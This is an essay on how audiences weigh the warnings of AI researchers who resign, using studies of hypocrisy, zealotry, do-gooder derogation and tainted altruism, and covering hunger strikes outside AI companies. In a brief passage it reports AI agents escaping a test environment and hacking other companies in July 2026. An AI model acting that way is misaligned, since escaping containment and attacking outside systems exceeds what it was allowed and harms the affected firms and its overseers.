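The solar ambassadors asked people to do what they had done themselves. Few people have an AI job to leave, so a departing researcher usually wants the public to accept a forecast or support a policy. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) tested a closer parallel. In the study, 3,646 American adults read about a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised his audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone asked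 about his own home, he described a modest one with a low energy bill in some versions and a large one with a high bill in others.

On a credibility scale from −1 to 1, the researcher with the modest home averaged 0.51 and the one with the large home 0.07. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), by the same team, found a similar gap, 0.55 against 0.00. Support for the policies differed much less. For five of the policies, it was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when the researcher had the modest home. For the sixth, promoting renewable energy, it was 0.07 points higher, which could easily be chance.

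The credibility scale probably exaggerates the damage. One of its six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, so part of the gap only shows that participants noticed the inconsistency. If every participant's answer to that question had changed from strong agreement to strong disagreement, it would account for 0.33 of the 0.44-point gap. The result for policy support doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a researcher who acts on a warning may gain a good deal of respect but a smaller increase in support for policies such as a temporary ban on improving models.

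In a separate survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described a researcher who used to fly constantly or waste energy at home. If he had since cut back, participants found him about as credible as the low-footprint researchers in the 2016 study. Partial reform, such as better light bulbs and a lower thermostat setting, helped his credibility about as much as a complete change. By analogy, a researcher's years of building AI may not count heavily against their warning once they have stopped.

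### When more consistency stops helping

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, measured the gain from acting consistently with one's advice and the possible penalty for taking this too far. They analysed responses from 2,204 people who read about Katherine Branner, presented as either an expert giving a talk or a neighbour. She described how she lived and recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10 percent more than the standard plan.

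In the unsustainable version, Branner ate a lot of meat, had not signed up for the plan and had one of the least efficient homes. In the middle version, she had signed up and cut down on meat and flying. In the highly sustainable version, she had also given up meat, cheese and flying, and her home was in the top 1 percent for efficiency.

| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility (−1 to 1) | Interest in the plan, expert (1 to 5) | Interest in the plan, neighbour (1 to 5) |
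|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.24 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.57 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Moving from the unsustainable to the middle lifestyle raised Branner's credibility by 0.33, and the highly sustainable lifestyle raised it no further. With experts and neighbours combined, interest in the plan was 0.10 points lower for the highly sustainable Branner than for the middle one, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 9 times in 100 if extreme abstinence had no effect. The study is therefore good evidence that inconsistency makes an advocate less persuasive, but only weak evidence that extreme consistency does. If extreme consistency does have this effect, one possible explanation is that people resent those who behave better than they do.

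Inconsistency reduced interest by 0.51 points for the expert, compared with 0.18 for the neighbour. AI researchers speak as experts, so the public may be less forgiving when they appear to ignore their own warnings. The results also suggest that a researcher who gives up building AI might gain most of the available credibility, and that also giving away all her savings might add little. But Branner described her good behaviour herself, and Sparkman and Attari note that people might react differently if they learned about it from someone else.

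### If they believe it, why are they still building it?

Critics often ask AI staff who warn of catastrophe why they have not resigned. The reasoning is that someone who believed the warning would leave, so staying is evidence of disbelief. The strength of that evidence depends on how many believers would actually leave.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of alarmed employees leave the industry in a given year, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. A listener who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular employee is alarmed should raise that estimate to 91 percent if she leaves, because alarmed employees are ten times as likely to leave. If she stays, the listener should lower it only to 49 percent, because nearly everyone stays, alarmed or not. But if 80 percent of alarmed employees would leave, her staying should lower the estimate to 17 percent. Critics who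 treat staying as proof of insincerity are assuming that the share of alarmed employees who would leave is closer to 80 percent than to 5 percent.

Employees who warn about AI risk but stay in their jobs can give reasons consistent with believing their warnings, such as having influence inside the company. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and if every worried employee left, nobody at the company would argue for caution. Someone who stays only for the salary can give the same reasons, so a listener needs to look at what the employee does. The reasons are more convincing from someone who works on safety, can name a release the company delayed or a test it added at their urging, and has said in advance what would make them quit. They are less convincing from someone who makes models more capable and cannot name a decision they changed.

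Another reply is that less careful rivals would carry on without them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all held back. More than 1,100 AI company employees made a similar point in the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

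In such a race, worried and unworried companies both keep building, so continuing to build is little evidence of what a company believes. Its response to a proposed joint slowdown is better evidence. A company that gave this reply sincerely would support rules that restricted itself along with its rivals, and would let outsiders check its compliance. One that just found the argument convenient might praise coordination in general but lobby against each specific proposal.

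A company can also slow down alone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The pause was stronger evidence of concern than a statement would have been, but a company whose software has just broken into other firms has good reason to pause even if it does not fear human extinction.

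Some employees may also think the benefits justify the danger. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of enormous progress in medicine could fully believe the warning and still want to build AI carefully. Others would find that gamble monstrous, but this disagreement is about values and does not show that the person is lying about the risk.

Those who leave usually say that they could not change the company from inside, or that their own work was adding to the danger. Evidence that they had raised objections with managers before resigning would support the first claim. Anyone who believes the second should avoid doing the same work elsewhere. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is consistent with his complaint that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, but it would not have been consistent with a claim that nobody should be building advanced AI.

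### What each act tells an outsider

Signing a letter requires the least of these employees. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control how fast AI automates its own research.

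Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. Their statement was more cautious than that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* and Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* both make clear that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not call for a pause. They therefore look less hypocritical for continuing to work on AI than they would if they had demanded an immediate stop.

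A signature is weak evidence of what any one employee believes. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies welcomed the statement, so their staff probably risked little by signing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises the wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He also concludes that many employees are "terrified", but this is hard to infer from a statement written so that people who are not terrified could sign it too. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one, although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. The number of signatures is better evidence for the narrower claim that concern about losing control of automated research is common among insiders, including senior ones.

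An employee who moves to safety work may lose no money, since they can keep the same salary and shares, but the move can still be evidence that they believe the danger is real. A specialist in training models who thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to give up that speciality to work on preventing it. The move is weaker evidence if the safety job is better paid or more prestigious, or if the old team was about to close.

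People resign for many reasons, so an outsider learns more from a researcher's next job than from the resignation itself. A researcher who goes straight to a competitor may have objected only to one company's safety practices. Leaving the industry is the most informative of these acts for a mid-career researcher, because their skills are worth far more to AI companies than to most other employers. However, nobody can tell on the day of a resignation whether the person has left for good.

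### Conduct that undercuts the warning

If a former employee calls for AI development to stop but keeps shares that would soar if it continued, that is only weak evidence that the person is insincere about expecting disaster. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of catastrophe can keep the shares for the 70 percent chance that it doesn't happen, since money will be useless if everyone is dead. Keeping them is harder to reconcile with a claim that it is wrong to profit from building AI. If the owner is not yet allowed to sell, keeping the shares is not evidence of the owner's views.

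The owner's plans for the money can matter too. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees, many of them about to become extremely rich, are looking for philanthropic causes to support. A binding promise to give away the proceeds would remove much of the personal incentive to talk up the company, but an intention to give later would not, because the employee could still change their mind.

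Audiences may also focus on the less important mismatch between a warner's words and actions. In the 2016 carbon-footprint study, people judged researchers more harshly for wasting energy at home than for flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint, as Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* points out. Attari and colleagues suggest that people may excuse flying as part of the job. The public might similarly condemn an AI researcher for keeping shares but overlook their years of making models more capable, which did more to bring about the danger.

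Moving to another AI company weakens some warnings more than others. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, and Sutskever signed under the name of Safe Superintelligence. Their jobs are compatible with wanting a way to coordinate a slowdown, but would be very hard to reconcile with a claim that no company can build advanced AI safely.

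A researcher can also lose the credibility gained by resigning. The climate researcher who reformed regained his credibility because people judged him by his current behavior. Judged the same way, an AI researcher who resigns in alarm and later returns to building models could lose credibility, and listeners would have reason to ask what had changed since the resignation.

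## Recognising when sacrifice is read as zealotry

Someone who gives up a fortune to warn about AI almost certainly believes the warning, but the sacrifice doesn't show how they came to believe it. They may have seen alarming evidence at work, or they may have arrived convinced and would have resigned whatever they found. A listener who suspects the second will see the person as a zealot, someone whose conviction no longer responds to evidence, and may trust the warning less because of the sacrifice. Some of Coxon's critics, who spoke of a "cult", seem to have reasoned this way.

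Reading a sacrifice as zealotry is an extreme form of knowledge bias, in which the listener takes the size of the speaker's loss as a sign that nothing could have changed the speaker's mind.

### How good news can look bad

Bhui and Gershman (2020), in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, studied how one message can push people in opposite directions. In online reviews, for example, a higher star rating normally suggests a better product, but fake reviewers mostly award five stars, so a perfect score could also come from fraud. Once a shopper has this other explanation, the high rating is weaker evidence of quality, an effect psychologists call "explaining away".

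In their model, a product's true quality is equally likely to be anything from one to five stars. Honest reviews match the true quality. Fake ones give five stars 80 percent of the time and four stars otherwise. Their formula gives these estimates of quality:

| Chance of fake reviews, before seeing the rating | Estimate after four stars | Estimate after five stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
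| 25% | 3.75 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.4 |

A trusting shopper prefers the five-star product, while a very suspicious shopper slightly prefers the four-star one. Both reason correctly from what they already believed.

Bhui and Gershman then asked 852 people how various ratings would affect their interest in a pair of earbuds, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each extra star added about 29 points. When participants learned that the retailer running the website also made the earbuds, and so had a reason to tolerate fake reviews, each star added only about 20. For 142 people, about one in six, a higher rating now reduced interest at some point on the rating scale. Those who discounted high ratings most also tended to become most suspicious of them, although the link was modest.

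Giving up a fortune to resign may work like the fifth star in a product review, which can suggest either a very good product or a fake review. Listeners will take the sacrifice as a sign of strong evidence if they think zealots are rare, and as a sign of zealotry if they think AI companies are full of them. The analogy is loose, because shoppers have seen plenty of fake reviews, while few people have any experience of judging AI researchers.

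### A worked example

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a related problem with protests. A political leader can learn from the size of a crowd, but learns nothing from the presence of extremists who would march in any case, so some of what they know never reaches the leader.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees. Fifty are zealots who would warn of catastrophe whatever the facts, and half of them would forfeit their shares to do it. Among the rest, 200 would warn if the danger were high and 50 if it were low, but only 5 percent of those who warned would forfeit their shares.

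| | Warnings if danger is high | Warnings if danger is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning is free | 50 + 200 = 250 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 2.5 |
| Warning costs the shares | 25 + 10 = 35 | 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 | about 1.3 |

A listener who initially put the probability of high danger at 10 percent should raise it to 22 percent after a warning that required no sacrifice, but only to 12 percent after one that did. Having to make a sacrifice deters half the zealots and 95 percent of everyone else, so most of the people who still speak would have done so regardless of the danger.

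If giving up shares is optional, an employee's warning is stronger evidence of danger when she keeps her shares than when she gives them up. In the example, 215 employees would warn and keep their shares if the danger were high, compared with 72.5 if it were low, a ratio of about 3.

A costly warning that looks like zealotry is still evidence of danger, though weak, because employees who respond to evidence are more likely to warn when the danger is high. A listener may reasonably give a zealot's resignation almost no weight, but would be wrong to treat it as a sign that AI is safe.

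### What the result depends on

The example assumes that zealots are ten times as willing as other worried employees to forfeit their shares. If they are k times as willing, the likelihood ratio of a costly warning is

(k + 4) / (k + 1)

| How many times as willing zealots are (k) | Likelihood ratio | A 10 percent estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 16% |
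| 10 | 1.27 | 12% |

A sacrifice weakens the warning when k is above 1 and strengthens it when k is below 1. It was below 1 in the earlier example, where the people who would warn regardless were opportunists unwilling to make the sacrifice. The number of zealots changes the size of the effect but not its direction. With 10 zealots instead of 50, the sacrifice still lowers the ratio, from 3.5 to 2.

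The value of k may also rise with the size of the loss. Many worried employees, zealots or not, might give up a month's pay to warn the public, but perhaps only zealots would give up nearly everything. A listener who believes this would find Kokotajlo, who risked 85 percent of his family's wealth, less convincing than if he had risked 10 percent.

Some research suggests that k could be well above 1. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* reports six studies of people's willingness to endorse fighting and dying for a cause. The best predictor was "identity fusion", a feeling of being at one with a group or cause, ahead of moral conviction and holding certain values sacred. But people can endorse a sacrifice they wouldn't make, and those devoted to a cause can still change their minds about the facts.

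A company could check the assumption by surveying its staff anonymously, though it would have little reason to publish the results. It would ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would give up their shares to warn about it, then repeat the survey after good and bad safety news. If the people whose estimates never changed were much more willing to give up their shares, or later resigned more often, k would be high.

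Outsiders can instead look at one person's history, checking whether the researcher's estimate of the danger has ever fallen and whether something specific prompted the resignation. Kokotajlo's account counts in his favour, since he said he lost confidence in OpenAI while working there. However, even a conviction that never changes may have started with good evidence. A researcher persuaded by a strong argument ten years ago may now ignore all new findings, but that would not weaken the original argument.

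### How people react to committed activists

Most experiments on extreme commitment concern activists. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when its members used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. They considered these tactics immoral and identified less with the activists. Support tended to fall even among natural sympathisers, according to *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020).

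Feinberg and his colleagues used "extreme" to mean harmful to others or highly disruptive. Resigning and forfeiting shares is neither, so their experiments offer little guidance on how people react to self-sacrifice. The experiments also measured support for a movement, and a person can dislike protesters while believing what they say.

James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that every participant read about a protest, whereas in real life extreme protests usually attract far more coverage than moderate ones. A movement might therefore gain support overall even if each person who hears about it is less impressed.

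Another experiment, *Does Climate Protest Work?*, surveyed 1,421 people and found no backfire. Peaceful marches increased support for the climate movement among Democrats and independents, and civil disobedience increased it among Democrats. Both gains came only from people who were already most certain that humans are changing the climate. If the same is true of AI, a dramatic resignation may sway only people who already fear the technology.

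Bashir and colleagues found that their participants stereotyped activists as militant and eccentric. In one experiment, summarised in University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013), 89 students read an article about women's rights. Some believed that a typical feminist activist had written it, and others that the writer was an atypical feminist or someone whose views they did not know. Those who attributed it to the typical activist were less inclined to act in support of women's rights. The team found the same pattern among 140 people recruited online, this time with an environmentalist.

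Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes a study in which the typical feminist attended rallies, while the atypical one held social events to raise money. Both women were working for the cause, so the study mainly compared styles of activism. Bashir's team nevertheless warned that "seemingly zealous dedication to a social cause may backfire". The results support the narrower conclusion that people are less willing to follow someone who fits an unflattering stereotype. That stereotype is not universal. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel found in 2023 that views of activists vary and can be positive.

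It is hard to find experiments that measure whether a hunger strike makes people believe the striker. Croco, Cunningham and Vincent (2023) came fairly close in *Protests and persuasion*. They asked American adults about groups using nonviolent tactics, including hunger strikes. Each tactic lowered approval of the group, but three out of four made people more willing to give the group media attention or a congressional hearing. This suggests that people can disapprove of a group and still be willing to listen to it, though they may not believe it. *The Martyrdom Effect* addresses a different question, whether people give more to a charity when they have to suffer for it themselves.

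### Hunger strikes outside AI companies

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Dazed (2025) reports that both had a background in AI. Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet planned to continue, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

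Going without food for a month is strong evidence of sincerity. But none of the three hunger strikers was resigning from the company he was protesting against. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) quotes a message in which Reichstadter based his appeal on other people's knowledge, asking the public to take experts' warnings seriously. A listener who already knew of those warnings therefore learned little about AI risk from his strike, and might learn more from a departing employee who gave up much less.

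*When Costs are Benefits* (Biggs, 2014) argues that Black Americans who went to jail during the US civil rights movement for trying to eat at segregated lunch counters gave white northerners credible evidence of how much segregation hurt them. Their willingness to suffer was credible because they knew that harm better than anyone. Reichstadter's hunger strike shows how much he fears AI, but his fear is good evidence of the danger only if he is well placed to judge it.

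Biggs also shows that people can rebut a charge of opportunism by suffering. In 1918 Gandhi was urging locked-out textile workers in India to hold firm when he learned of a complaint that he travelled by car and ate well while they starved. The next day he gave up food and cars. Hostile observers can still dismiss such sacrifices by accusing hunger strikers of eating in secret, or by calling people who die for a cause deranged or duped.

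Reichstadter's past gives sceptics another explanation for his sacrifice. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Police had also arrested him for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices. A listener can fairly infer that he needs less persuading than most people to make a sacrifice. That doesn't make him a poor judge of evidence, since the science supports his alarm about the climate.

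A hunger strike can also work without convincing anyone. *Starving for change* found that hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 were typically small and brief, and relatively successful against governments. A government may give in because it fears embarrassment or a death. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026, hoped for this kind of pressure. He said it would be "bad press" for the company if he had to go more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Neither company responded to the 2025 strikers, Morgan reports, and Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* notes that Anthropic did not pause development.

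### Cues that suggest zealotry or evidence

Listeners rarely know how a researcher's view has changed, so they judge from how the person talks and what is publicly known about them. Some of these cues may sway listeners without helping them tell a zealot from anyone else.

A calm tone is one of them. Morgan describes Reichstadter's expression as "calm concern", but Reichstadter ended his strike with a statement about a "malignant conspiracy" protected by "corrupt and inept governments". Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that Trazzi led a march in July 2026 at which protesters chanted expletives about Altman and Amodei. Language like this fits the militant stereotype that put off Bashir's participants. But tone is an unreliable sign of zealotry, because anyone who expects their children to die has good reason to be angry, and a zealot can learn to speak calmly.

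Stated uncertainty is more informative when the speaker says what evidence would change the estimate. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent and names a test result that would halve it has given listeners a way to catch them ignoring evidence. A percentage alone is much less informative, because a zealot can quote one too. A high estimate can also be open to revision, as when someone has moved from 40 to 70 percent over the past year and can explain the change.

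Concessions to the other side are harder for a zealot to make. Coxon made one when he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. Bhui and Gershman cite earlier research in which admitting a weakness made a source more credible, and they found a hint of this in their own experiment. A fictional car-rental company told customers that it was only second in its market and therefore tried harder. When cars were expensive to maintain, which made being the smaller company a more serious drawback, 5.9 percent of participants mentioned its honesty, compared with 3.8 percent when maintenance was cheap. A concession is most revealing when it weakens the speaker's case, and admitting that AI has some benefits hardly does that.

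Someone who belonged to a movement before joining the company is more likely to be a zealot, because they may have arrived already alarmed and left without learning anything new. But someone who has worried about AI for ten years may also have studied the arguments far more carefully than a recent convert. The important question is whether they can point to something they learned inside the company that changed their mind, even on a narrow question.

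Giving a date for catastrophe invites comparison with failed doomsday prophets. It also exposes the speaker to being wrong in public, which vaguer warnings avoid. Listeners learn most from what the speaker does as the date approaches. A speaker who keeps postponing it without explanation, rather than revising it in either direction as evidence comes in, looks like a zealot.

Putting a date on catastrophe doesn't seem to put everyone off. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the campaign group PauseAI was gaining about 100 volunteers a week. It gained 681 in the week of Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. PauseAI also held protests in three cities that week, so his warning may not account for the whole increase. The new volunteers were probably worried about AI already,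 and the figure leaves out anyone who read the warning and decided that Coxon was a fanatic.

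## Recognising when a principled exit feels like a reproach

An employee who stays at an AI company may agree with a departing colleague's warning and still resent the colleague. Resigning on principle implies that staying is wrong, and the people who stay may protect their self-image by disparaging the person who left. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation. Unlike suspecting the colleague of zealotry, it doesn't require doubting their judgement.

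Monin (2007) gives the example of a friend who spends her evenings volunteering at a soup kitchen. People who compare themselves with her may wonder whether they ought to volunteer too, or whether they have her strength of will. Someone whose colleague resigns over safety may likewise wonder whether they should leave too, and whether they would dare.

### People who had already gone along

Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, ran four experiments about people who refuse on principle to do what others have done. In the first, some participants made a speech against their own beliefs and then rated someone who had refused to make one.

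The other three experiments used a burglary case. Reinhart (2017) explains in *Resenting moral rebels* that participants picked the most likely of three suspects, and the descriptions pointed to a Black man with a criminal record and no alibi. They then saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either picked the same man or refused to choose, calling it offensive to make a Black man the obvious suspect. In the second and third experiments, observers rated the other participant without first choosing a suspect.

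Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning that people liked the person more.

| Experiment | Who gave the rating | Person who complied | Person who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 60 people | Those who had complied | 0.59 | −0.50 |
| Speech, 60 people | Observers | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Burglary, 49 people | Those who had complied | 0.50 | −0.67 |
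| Burglary, 49 people | Observers | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Burglary, 117 men | Those who had complied | 1.63 | 0.53 |

The blog prints the first −0.50 without its minus sign, but the reported size of the difference makes sense only if the value is negative. Observers in the 117-man experiment showed no reliable preference.

Participants who had accused the Black suspect expected the rebel to reject them, and this expectation helped explain why they disliked him. In the fourth experiment, participants who first wrote about a time when they had shown a quality they valued in themselves did not reject the rebel. This suggests that people are less defensive when they already feel good about themselves.

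These findings are shakier than they look in the table. Neither difference in the 49-person experiment was reliable on its own, and Replication Index argues that the results across the studies are suspiciously uniform. A 2015 replication of the fourth experiment tested 75 people online. As in the original, those who had complied preferred the obedient person, by 0.98 to 0.27, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Monin objected that the replicators had replaced an eight-minute writing exercise in the laboratory with a short online question. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes this attempt and another from 2023 as failures.

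*When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, a study of consumers, found that people disparaged others who made sustainable choices for moral reasons only when those choices made their own look bad. People whose own conduct was not in question rated moral consumers more highly than self-interested ones.

### Expecting to be judged

Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied how meat-eaters see vegetarians, who can seem to criticise other people just by not eating meat. They asked 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous".

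The same students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than meat-eaters, at 0.53 versus 0.21 on a scale from −3 to 3. They expected vegetarians to see a much wider gap, rating themselves 2.02 and meat-eaters −0.87. Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior also chose more negative words. People can therefore consider a group more moral and still find its members annoying.

To test whether expecting judgement causes the hostility, Minson and Monin asked 255 other meat-eating students the same questions in one of two orders. Those who first thought about how vegetarians would judge them gave vegetarians an average negativity score of 3.79 out of 7, compared with 3.62 for those who rated vegetarians first. The difference was small, but thinking about being judged had given the students no new information about vegetarians.

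Meat-eaters also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up with 67 people, they expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, but vegetarians actually rated it at −0.33. Employees who stay at an AI company may similarly overestimate how harshly a departing colleague judges them.

Disliking vegetarians did not make the students more hostile to vegetarianism. Those who had thought about being judged before rating vegetarians defended meat-eating slightly less afterwards, scoring 4.92 out of 7 against 5.15. Minson and Monin suggest that students who had already taken out their irritation on vegetarians felt less need to attack vegetarianism. The researchers had not predicted this result and call it tentative. If it holds for AI companies, an employee who calls a former colleague self-righteous may still come to accept that colleague's warning.

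### When generosity sets an unwelcome standard

Resentment can also lead a group to push people out. Parks and Stone, in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group* (2010), set out to study how people treat members who abuse a shared resource, but found that participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and took little. Two follow-up studies found the same thing, and showed that participants weren't simply confused by the generous member or unable to predict that member's behaviour.

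In a fourth study, some participants objected to the unselfish member because they thought the member set an undesirable standard for everyone else, and others because they thought the member was breaking the group's rules. Only the first reason resembles feeling reproached. If an AI company treats discretion as a rule, colleagues may resent a public resignation for breaking that rule, even if they feel no guilt about staying.

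An experiment with children helps separate the two explanations. *Do-gooder derogation in children* compared reactions to a generous character and an ungenerous one who differed equally from the child's own level of giving. Children generally preferred the generous character, but this preference was weaker when another child had outdone them. Being outdone by an adult did not weaken it. If employees react similarly, an engineer should feel more threatened when another engineer of the same age resigns than when someone like Hinton does.

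*No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of research on the social costs of helping, describes economic games in which a persistent minority of players spend their own money to fine cooperative partners.

### Good deeds that also pay

People sometimes judge a good deed harshly because the person who did it also gained from it. This can happen without the listener feeling guilty. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, told participants about Frank Mulberry, who wanted to attract customers to his department stores. In one version of the story he gave millions to charity for the publicity, and in another he spent the same amount on advertising. Some participants also read a reminder of what he could have done instead. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample. The table gives participants' average opinion of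 Mulberry on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Gave to charity | Bought advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 145 people | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| Original, with reminder | 6.53 | 5.49 |
| Replication, 501 people | 5.28 | 6.76 |
| Replication, with reminder | 6.56 | 5.58 |

People thought less of Mulberry when he helped a charity than when he helped only himself, but reminding them that he could have spent the money on advertising reversed their preference. Newman and Cain attribute the initial preference to people comparing a self-interested donor with someone who gives for purely unselfish reasons, a comparison they don't make when a man buys advertising.

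In another of Newman and Cain's experiments, participants who imagined choosing a fundraiser for a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in potential income to avoid hiring someone who would profit from the work. When the fundraising was for a corporation, they gave up $59,090. A fourth experiment described how the clothing company Gap gave half the profits on certain products to fight disease. Mentioning that Gap kept the other half lowered liking from 5.91 to 5.16. But Gap's morality ratings were still about the same as those from people who had heard nothing about the donation, so a good deed that also brings a profit doesn't always look worse than no good deed.

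A researcher who resigns in alarm and then raises money for a new company could meet the same reaction. People may compare him with an imaginary researcher who resigned and gained nothing, and never ask why a colleague stayed and kept her shares. A journalist could correct this by mentioning that the researcher could also have stayed and collected his shares.

Listeners should allow for his new interests, but they would go too far if they trusted him less than a colleague with an equally large stake who never resigned. The replication suggests that people may do this, since participants rated Mulberry as more deceptive when he gave to charity (5.06 versus 3.36).

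### Who should resent a departing researcher most

These experiments suggest that a resignation should draw the most hostility from colleagues who do similar work, share some of the researcher's fears and have decided to stay. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has little to feel guilty about. If he criticises the warning, it is probably because he disagrees with it.

Employees who hold shares probably feel the reproach more strongly, because the shares make staying look self-interested. This is a guess, since none of the experiments gave participants a large financial stake to protect. It would also be hard to test, because shareholders have a financial reason to discredit a critic even if they feel no guilt.

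Kokotajlo refused to sign exit papers that most departing employees had signed, which makes his case unusually close to the burglary experiments. If the same pattern held, former colleagues who had already signed would have been more inclined to resent him than current employees, who had not yet faced that choice.

Most members of the public have never had to choose whether to leave an AI company, so they should be the least likely to disparage a researcher who does. That could change if the researcher also said that using AI products was wrong, since many listeners use them. Sparkman and Attari found a hint of a penalty for extreme abstinence, which would fit this.

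A researcher who resigns might provoke less hostility by saying that decent people can have good reasons to stay, since people seem to react to the judgement they expect and may expect more of it than there is. The consumer study also suggests that a personal reason for leaving would cause less irritation than a moral one. But a researcher who believes that nobody should be building advanced AI can't honestly excuse those who do, and one who cites only personal reasons gives the public less cause for alarm.

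### What colleagues have said in public

The best-known public replies from OpenAI's staff in 2024 were less hostile than these predictions suggest. When Leike left in May, complaining about safety, Altman replied on X by praising his work, saying he was sad to see him go and agreeing that the company had much more to do. Altman's statement on the exit terms the next day did not attack the people who had refused to sign.

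Altman leads the company, so he had reason to feel accused, but he also had reason to sound gracious, which makes his praise weak evidence of how he felt. Still, praise can be sincere. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that research on punishment suggests people may react positively to those who object on moral grounds, because objecting can reaffirm the group's shared values. In 2026, several people still working at AI companies publicly supported Coxon.

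Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, was more critical in June 2024, after Kokotajlo, Saunders and others published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Achiam accepted that whistleblowers need some protection, but objected that the proposal would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He thought this could be dangerous and would lead colleagues to exclude safety staff from sensitive discussions.

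That is a serious objection whatever Achiam felt about his former colleagues. The letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, which leaves open who decides whether those channels have failed. Someone could support the right to warn and still want to know who decides.

Other criticisms of departing researchers deserve an answer on their merits, such as that they are poor forecasters or that their exit leaves the company less careful. A former colleague may also know that the researcher never raised the problem internally. A resentful person can be right about any of these points. One way to find the substance in a criticism is to set aside everything about the researcher's character and see what is left to check. If a critic calls a researcher self-righteous and says she never worked on the systems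 she describes, only the claim about her job is left.

Employees who speak publicly under their own names may also be unusual, because a resentful colleague can complain in private or say nothing for fear of looking petty. Even an insulting post could come from guilt, honest disagreement or worry about the share price, and readers can't tell which from the post alone.

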